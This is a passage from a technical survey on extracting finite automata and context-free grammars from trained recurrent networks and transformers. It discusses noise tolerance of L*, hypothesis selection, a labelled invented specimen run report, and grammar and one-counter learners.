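| Input | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.15% | 4.1 |
| Input | 0.08% | 0.002% | 0.08% | 39.5 |
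| Counter | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 0.48 |
| Counter | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.12% | 0.68 |
| Counter | 0.025% | 0.035% | 0.021% | 0.71 |

With 0.1% output noise, the learner removed about 94% of the noise. The learned automaton disagreed with the device almost only on words whose answers the device had reversed. With 1% noise, the learned automaton was wrong on about one word in eight, compared with either the original or the device. It was therefore useless as a model of either, although the device itself agreed with the original on 99% of words.

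The threshold is near 0.25%, or one word in 400, but the gain is unstable because it divides by a number close to zero. For 0.1% output noise, Ye and colleagues report gains of 3.6, 6.5, 8.9 and 15.8 in four experiments with the same main settings. For 0.25%, the four gains range from 0.4 to 2.6. In an earlier version of the paper, Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022) report the same results for the first three kinds of noise but give the size of the DFAs as 10 to 50 states, so the exact range of sizes is also uncertain.

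With counter noise, the gain stayed below 1 at every noise level. Ye and colleagues conclude that the learner tries to learn the noisy device when the noise has structure. The learned automaton was closer to the device than to the original, but it captured little of the counter. At a noise level of 0.14%, the original DFA disagreed with the device on 0.14% of words and the learned automaton on 0.12%. At 1.2%, the original DFA described the device better than the learned automaton did. The learner apparently found some of the extra words that the counter accepts and generalised too widely from them.

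For the forbidden beginnings, Ye and colleagues compared the learned automaton with the original DFA and with a second DFA that accepts every word beginning with aaa. They report that the learned automaton was closer to the original, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3. This is weak evidence because the learned automaton's published distances to the two DFAs add up to less than the distance between those DFAs, which is impossible if all three are averages over the same cases.

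### Too few rounds and too many

The tree learner adds one state per round, so it needs at least 59 counterexamples to reach a DFA with 60 states. If it stops sooner, its automaton is too small to be exact. To choose the limit, Ye and colleagues measured the distance to the original every 20 rounds in trial runs with output noise. The distance levelled off after about 250 rounds, apart from rare peaks that they don't explain. A run that stops at a peak returns a much worse automaton than the hypotheses just before and after it, so comparing the last few hypotheses is worthwhile.

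Once the learner has found the original DFA, nearly all further counterexamples are words with reversed answers, and it adds states to account for them. After 250 rounds, the automata were on average about twice as large as the originals. Word length also affected the results. With 0.1% output noise, the gain was 2.3 when words averaged 9 letters, 10.9 when they averaged 199 and 1.8 when they averaged 999. Ye and colleagues suggest that short words give too little information about the language and that very long ones lead to overfitting.

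They also tested a rule for choosing a smaller hypothesis.

1. Save the current hypothesis every ten rounds.
2. At the end, calculate the probability that the last automaton accepts a random word, and take a thousandth of it as the threshold.
3. Go through the saved hypotheses from the smallest upwards, and return the first one whose distance from the last automaton is within the threshold.

With 0.1% output noise, this reduced the average size from 67 states to 45, close to the average of about 40 for the originals, and the gain stayed about the same. With 1% noise, it reduced the size only from 183 states to 182. Looser thresholds gave smaller automata, but the gain was much worse and mostly below 1.

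The rule compares automata only with each other, so it needs no further queries to the network and no knowledge of the target. Tying the threshold to the probability of acceptance makes sense for languages with few words, such as balanced parentheses, because an automaton that rejects everything could pass a fixed threshold.

### Why a trained network is a harder case

Ye and colleagues did not test trained networks, which they leave for future work. They explain their results by saying that random noise leaves no structure to learn. With output noise, the device's language is almost certainly one that no computer program can list, because there are only countably many programs and the chance that infinitely many random choices produce exactly the language of any one of them is zero.

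By this definition, a trained network's mistakes always have structure, because the network is itself a program. But structure in this sense cannot be what matters in practice. If the device drew its random choices from a good pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed, it would also be a program, and the learner would almost certainly perform just as well.

It is more useful to ask whether a network that misclassifies one word also misclassifies similar words. In the runs by Weiss and colleagues, this often happened. The e-mail network, for example, accepted several words without an @ sign. A learner will treat such groups of mistakes as part of the language.

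The poorly trained networks in the time-limit experiment also misclassified more than a fifth of their test words, far above the 0.25% noise level at which the tree learner began to fail.

Angluin's L* is probably also more sensitive to noise than the tree learner. Its hypotheses must reproduce every answer in the table, so one wrong cell can separate two prefixes that belong in the same state. If 0.1% of the answers were wrong, the table for the 20th hypothesis on balanced parentheses with 28 letters would have about 118 wrong cells, while the tree learner would receive six or seven wrong answers.

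In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024), Dave, Giles and colleagues trained more than 3,000 small networks, using ten random starting points for each configuration, and extracted automata both with L* and by clustering hidden states. For Tomita's fifth language, whose smallest DFA has four states, the largest automata from L* had more than 200 states, while clustering gave fewer than ten states for most starting points. On languages of nested brackets, L* sometimes produced automata that classified no more than half of the test words correctly.

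Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is more stable. Marzouk concluded the opposite from an earlier comparison, in which L* was faster, recovered the exact automaton more often and generalised better.

Dave and colleagues measured accuracy in a way that favours clustering. They compared each automaton with the target language, not with the network, so an automaton that reproduces the network's mistakes scores lower. For each network, they also extracted five automata by clustering and kept the one that did best on validation words, but they ran L* only once.

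But this cannot explain all of L*'s poor results. If a network classifies about 95% of the test words correctly and the automaton about 50%, the two must disagree on at least 45% of them, so the automaton is a poor description of the network as well as of the target.

### Closest to the network or closest to the target

The network for the digits 1 to 5 shows why it may make sense to report two automata from one run. L* found the correct seven-state DFA early and ended with 118 states, and both automata agree with the network on every training word. The seven-state automaton represents the rule the network was meant to learn, but it doesn't show that the network accepts `aca11`. The 118-state automaton accounts for such words, though the rule is hard to recognise in it.

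If L* had saved every hypothesis in that run, and distances were measured on the training words, the selection rule of Ye and colleagues would have returned the seven-state automaton or a smaller one. That result would be good for someone who wants to know the underlying rule, but would mislead someone who wants to check whether the network is safe to use.

An early hypothesis is not always closer to the target than a later one. For example, none of the automata known from the e-mail run describes e-mail addresses well. Finding the hypothesis closest to the target requires labelled examples from another source, or a person who knows the rule, because queries to the network only show how the network classifies strings.

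Someone who wants to describe the network should choose the hypothesis that agrees with it most often on one sample of words, then measure the agreement rate again on a fresh sample. Someone who instead wants to recover the target language should use labelled examples to choose the hypothesis, and should not present the result as a description of the network.

If the two choices differ, it is useful to list some words on which they disagree and run the network on them. If one automaton matches the target exactly, the network misclassifies any listed word on which it agrees with the other automaton. On the remaining listed words, only the other automaton is wrong.

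### A specimen report

Repeated runs can vary the teacher's random test words or the network itself, and a report should state which it varied. Mayr repeated Bounded-L* on the same network with new random test words, which shows how much the result depends on the teacher. Dave and colleagues trained a new network for each starting point, so their figures combine differences between networks with differences between extractions. If the teacher makes no random choices, repeating the run on the same network gives the same automaton.

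The following report describes an invented run on an LSTM whose target has five states and three letters.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Learner and teacher | Angluin's L*; random test words, with the shortest disagreement returned |
| Budget | 600 seconds; no limit on states, rounds or query length |
| How the run ended | Time ran out during table repair, 358 seconds after the ninth counterexample |
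| Automaton kept for the network | Hypothesis 9, the last one proposed; 64 states, all transitions present; refuted by an 11-letter word |
| Automaton kept for the target | Hypothesis 4; 5 states; identical to the target DFA |
| Progress | Hypothesis 4 after 3 seconds (5 states); hypothesis 7 after 41 seconds (23 states); hypothesis 9 after 240 seconds (64 states) |
| Longest membership query | 31 letters |
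| Disagreement with the network, average length 10 | Hypothesis 9: 150 of 10,000 fresh words, or 1.5% (95% interval 1.3% to 1.8%); hypothesis 4: 260 words, or 2.6% (2.3% to 2.9%) |
| Disagreement with the network, length 50 | Hypothesis 9: 410 of 10,000 fresh words, or 4.1% (3.7% to 4.5%) |
| Certificate for the number of states | At least 71 states, from 71 prefixes and 12 suffixes; file with the network's answers on up to 852 words |
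| Confirmed mistakes of the network | Five of the nine counterexamples, listed with the network's answers |
| Repeated runs | Ten runs on the same network with new random test words; all cut off; 38 to 97 states; disagreement of 1.2% to 2.3% at average length 10; hypothesis identical to the target DFA in eight runs |

The certificate gives more states than hypothesis 9 has because L* continued to separate rows after proposing it. The entry on how the run ended also helps readers choose the next budget. L* spent more than half its time on one round that it didn't complete, so a slightly longer limit might still return the same 64-state automaton. The error rate almost triples at the second, longer word length, which the first figure alone would not show.

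## Can the growing series of automata show what the network computes?

When L* is stopped early, each automaton it has produced is right only up to some depth or length, but the way the automata grow can suggest a rule without that limit. On balanced parentheses, for example, a reader soon sees that each hypothesis adds one level of nesting and can guess that the pattern continues forever.

Writing this guess down takes a stronger formalism than DFAs, such as a context-free grammar. This is a list of rules for replacing a symbol with letters and further symbols. Three rules with the single symbol S generate all balanced words:

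- S → λ
- S → S S
- S → ( S )

To derive `(())`, we start with S, apply the last rule twice and then replace the remaining S with the empty word.

### From automata to a grammar

Yellin and Weiss automate this guess. They treat L*'s hypotheses as better and better approximations to a context-free language and look for the rules that lead from each hypothesis to the next.

Their building block is a pattern, a small automaton with one entry state and one exit state, which may be the same state. Two patterns can combine into a larger one, and the state where they meet is called its join. A new pattern can be added only at a join or at the initial state of the whole automaton.

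In the run on parentheses worked out by hand, the important pattern is P, the loop that goes from depth 0 to depth 1 on `(` and back on `)`. P combines a pattern for `(` with one for `)`, and its join is the state for depth 1.

1. Collect the hypotheses in order and leave out their sinks.
2. Follow the same words through each automaton and the next, and mark what the two have in common. The rest of the later automaton is new. Between hypotheses 2 and 3, the new part is the state for depth 2, with one transition to it from depth 1 and one back. This is a copy of P that starts at the join of P. Between hypotheses 3 and 4, it is another copy, which starts at the join of the previous one.
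3. Count how many steps add each pattern, and discard every pattern with fewer than two such votes as noise. P gets one vote for each step from hypothesis 2 onwards. The step from hypothesis 1 to hypothesis 2 gives no vote, because it only removes two wrong transitions.
4. Write a rule for each place where a remaining pattern attaches. Here the rule is "attach P to the join of P". The starting rule, "begin with P", comes from the last automaton, because the first few are often wrong.
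5. Translate the rules into a grammar. P is a loop, so "begin with P" allows any number of P's in a row. "Attach P to the join of P" allows the same between `(` and `)`.

The result simplifies to the three-rule grammar above. For two kinds of brackets, the automatic translation gives 12 rules with 10 symbols, although four rules with one symbol would be enough.

P has two votes after hypothesis 4, which has only five states. The rules generate hypotheses 2, 3, 4 and so on without end, and the language of the rules is the union of the languages these automata accept. Each automaton accepts a regular language, but the union is not regular because it contains balanced words of every depth. Yellin and Weiss also prove that if a set of rules generates a series exactly and contains nothing superfluous, it is the only such set and their method finds it.

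### Results on fifteen languages

Yellin and Weiss applied the method to their LSTM runs on 15 languages and compared each resulting grammar by hand with the one that had produced the training words. Ten grammars were correct, one was nearly correct and four were wrong.

| Target language | Automata | Patterns before and after voting | Votes for each remaining pattern | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
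| a^n b^n | 18 | 1, 1 | 16 | correct |
| n times a or b, then n times c or d | 16 | 1, 1 | 14 | correct |
| n times ab or cd, then n times ef or gh | 14 | 6, 4 | 2 to 4 | wrong |
| (ab)^n (cd)^n | 8 | 2, 1 | 5 | correct |
| (abc)^n (def)^n | 10 | 2, 1 | 7 | correct |
| n times ab or c, then n times de or f | 22 | 9, 4 | 3 to 16 | wrong |
| Two kinds of brackets | 24 | 2, 2 | 11 | correct |
| Three kinds of brackets | 22 | 5, 4 | 2 to 9 | nearly correct |
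| Four kinds of brackets | 30 | 6, 4 | 5 to 8 | correct |
| Nesting with abcde and vwxyz as brackets | 6 | 2, 1 | 3 | correct |
| Nesting opened by ab or c, closed by de or f | 24 | 6, 3 | 5 to 12 | wrong |
| Two kinds of brackets that must alternate | 28 | 2, 2 | 13 | correct |
| One kind of bracket, with a, b and c anywhere | 9 | 6, 1 | 2 | correct |
| Two kinds of brackets, with a, b and c anywhere | 17 | 5, 2 | 5 to 7 | correct |
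| One kind of bracket, with d and abc anywhere | 13 | 6, 4 | 3 to 6 | wrong |

Three of the four failures involve a choice between alternatives, such as ab or c, where at least one has more than one letter. L* tends to find such alternatives in different rounds, as it did with ef and gh, and the method cannot recombine them. Choices between single letters caused no trouble, probably because L* extends each prefix by every letter at once and so finds both in the same round.

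In the fourth failure, every automaton required a d between an opening bracket and its closing bracket, although the d is optional in the target. Yellin and Weiss list this under noise from the network but do not explain it. Running the network on `()` would show whether the requirement came from the network or from L*.

With k kinds of brackets, there are k² ways to nest one directly inside another, and the series must also include an example of each. The run on three kinds missed some of these combinations. It also produced one wrong rule, because an erroneous pattern happened to occur twice. A threshold of three votes removed that rule, but higher thresholds often discarded correct patterns in other runs.

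The success rate is probably higher than it would be on an arbitrary network, because Yellin and Weiss chose only languages that their rules can express. In one successful case, the only remaining pattern had just two votes from eight steps.

"Correct" here also means that the grammar matches the target, and nobody tested the grammars against the networks. Voting removes much of the evidence of a network's mistakes, since an odd pattern that occurs once may be something the network really does. Yellin and Weiss accept this. They want a grammar that extends what the network has learned to unlimited depth, and they suggest using it to correct the network on deeply nested words. They also propose training several networks on one language and keeping only the rules that recur, which should bring the grammar closer to the target but could take it further from any single network.

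### Learning a grammar through trees

A learner can also look for a grammar from the start instead of waiting for a series of DFAs. Barbot, Bollig and colleagues do this in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021). The user divides the alphabet into opening, closing and neutral letters. The learner can then represent every well-formed word as a tree, in which each opening letter has two branches. The left branch holds everything between the opening letter and its matching closing letter, and the right branch starts with that closing letter and holds everything after it.

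For `(())`, the root is the outer `(`. Its left branch is the tree for `()`, and its right branch is the outer `)` with nothing after it. A tree automaton works from the leaves to the root and gives each subtree a state that depends only on its top letter and the states of its branches. For balanced parentheses it needs two states, apart from one for malformed trees:

- An empty leaf gets state B, for "balanced".
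- A `)` above a subtree in state B gets state C, for "closing".
- A `(` with B on the left and C on the right gets state B.

These rules work at every depth, because the tree already shows which parentheses belong together. A DFA has to work this out by counting.

The learner is a version of L* with trees in its table. To answer a membership query about a well-formed tree, it reads off the tree's word and runs the network on it. For equivalence queries, Barbot and colleagues combine random sampling with A* search, which explores the most promising of the network's hidden states first. They report good preliminary results on recurrent networks from earlier work. When asked about the paper, they said that learners that work directly with a stack, without trees, might need fewer queries, but that they had not compared the two approaches.

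Da Silva and Yovine continued this line of work in November 2026. They replaced the search of the hidden states with random trees, so the learner needs only the network's accept-or-reject outputs. On each of 15 exact target languages taken from Barbot and colleagues, the learner finished with at most four states and fewer than 5,000 membership queries. For their transformer trained on balanced parentheses, it produced exactly the right grammar.

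But we can learn little about the transformer from this result, because every well-formed word over two parentheses is balanced. A learner that queries only well-formed words therefore queries only words that the target accepts, and it would get the same answers and produce the same grammar from a network that accepted every word.

The malformed words that a network accepts can also show how it departs from the grammar. Da Silva and Yovine built an artificial target that accepts all balanced words and any balanced word with one extra `)` in front. When they allowed queries about malformed words, the target accepted 1,777 of them, all with too many closing parentheses. The transformer made mistakes in both directions, accepting 4,464 malformed words with too many closing parentheses and 5,071 with too many opening ones.

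If the user does not know which letters open and close, another program may be able to find out. *V-Star* (Jia and Tan, 2024) infers the nesting structure from sample inputs to a computer program. One could also reuse the words in a cut-off run's table, since the network has already labelled them. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) presents a method that learns from a fixed set of labelled words, but it needs the role of each letter beforehand.

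### Looking for a part that repeats

A one-counter automaton is a DFA with a counter, a whole number that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Daniel Neider and Christof Löding designed a learner for the case where each letter always changes the counter in the same way. *Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata* (Bruyère, Pérez and Staquet, 2021) describes how their learner works.

1. The learner sets a limit on the counter and uses a version of L* to learn a DFA for the words that stay within it. This step ends, because the limited language is regular.
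2. It sorts the DFA's states into levels by counter value and looks for a block of levels followed by an identical block.
3. It assumes that the block repeats forever, builds a one-counter automaton from it and asks an equivalence query. If several blocks fit, it tries them all.
4. If no candidate is right, it uses a counterexample that exceeds the limit, raises the limit and starts again.

For balanced parentheses, a limit of 2 is enough. The DFA then has one state for each of the depths 0, 1 and 2, and the levels for depths 1 and 2 look alike. If every later level looks the same, the counter can replace them all. This DFA is the same as hypothesis 3 of the ordinary run, except for its sink. If an orderly run is cut off, one could therefore search its last hypothesis for repeating levels without querying the network again.

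The repeating part can be very large even if the one-counter automaton is small. *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (Penelle and Sreejith, 2025) gives an example where each word consists of n a's, a marker for some prime number, n − 1 b's and a final a. The word belongs to the language if the prime divides n. With markers for 2 and 3, the levels repeat every six steps. With markers for 2, 3, 5 and 7, they repeat only every 210 steps, although a one-counter automaton needs only about 20 states. A learner that waits for two complete blocks has to reach a counter value of at least 420.

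Their own learner avoids this. It first runs L* until the DFA is correct on all words up to a certain length, then looks for single chains of states whose counter values rise by equal amounts, not whole repeating blocks. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the smallest one-counter automaton, but the teacher must always return a shortest counterexample. For a network, this can mean testing every shorter word.

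Most other learners for general one-counter automata need a teacher that reveals the counter's value after each word. The learner of Bruyère and colleagues needs this too, as does the one in *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries* (Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith, 2024). A network does not report this value, but one could perhaps read it from an LSTM that visibly counts in one entry of its cell state.

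No published work appears to have run any of these one-counter learners on a trained network. Bruyère and colleagues tested theirs on random automata and on a program that checks JSON documents, and Mathew and colleagues used random automata.

Adding a counter to the automata doesn't always stop their growth either. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) presents a learner that handled automata with up to 100 states, but warns that it may produce larger and larger one-counter automata and never finish.

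### When the formalism fits

Each method can describe only certain languages, and none of the three classes contains the others.

| Language | Pattern rules | Trees | One counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced parentheses | yes | yes | yes |
| Two kinds of brackets | yes | yes | no |
| Equally many a's and b's | yes | no | yes |
| a^n x b^n | no | yes | yes |
| Palindromes | probably not | no | no |

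A single counter cannot handle two kinds of brackets because it cannot store the order in which they opened. Trees fail on the language of strings with equally many a's and b's because neither letter is always the opening bracket. If a opened and b closed, ba would be malformed, but it belongs to the language.

The pattern rules fail on a^n x b^n because a rule inserts letters at one place in a word. Inserting ab in the middle of ab gives aabb, but no single insertion turns axb into aaxbb. Yellin and Weiss prove this limit, and they suspect that the rules can't express palindromes either. A context-free grammar for palindromes needs only a few rules, so the difficulty lies in finding the grammar.

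Like L*, other learners with a perfect teacher may never finish if the network's language is outside the class they can learn. For example, if no tree automaton describes the language, the tree learner can refine its hypothesis forever.

Yellin and Weiss's method also needs several rounds of orderly growth, because a pattern gets another vote only when it recurs. It is therefore unlikely to help with the disorderly runs on regular targets.

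### Predicting the next counterexample

A grammar from a run that was cut off is a conjecture about all words L* has not queried. Unlike a single hypothesis, it also predicts how the run should continue, so it is easy to test.

On balanced parentheses, the grammar and hypothesis k first disagree on the word with k opening parentheses followed by k closing ones. If the grammar describes the network, the network should accept this word and reject near misses, such as the same word with one more or one fewer closing parenthesis. A network that accepts every word would pass a test without near misses.

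After eight counterexamples, the same grammar would have fitted both the LSTM and the GRU trained on parentheses. It correctly predicted the LSTM's ninth counterexample, but the GRU's ninth was an unbalanced word that the network accepted. That word shows that the grammar does not describe the GRU, though the grammar still correctly describes the target language.

We can test the words the grammar predicts before L* reaches them. L* would have to propose 100 hypotheses before a word with 100 levels became its next counterexample. With the grammar, we can write that word down after four hypotheses and run the network on it once.

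Testing depths from 2 to 128, doubling each time, takes only seven words, plus their near misses. If the network follows the grammar at depth 32 and fails at depth 64, we can keep halving the gap until we find a depth at which it follows the grammar but fails at the next. It may also fail at smaller depths that we skipped.

Passing such tests supports the grammar only at the depths and for the kinds of word we have tried. Tests that use only words made of parentheses, for example, would miss the GRU's error, because it involved the letter v. We should therefore also draw random words from the grammar, alter some by a letter or two, and check whether the network and the grammar still agree.
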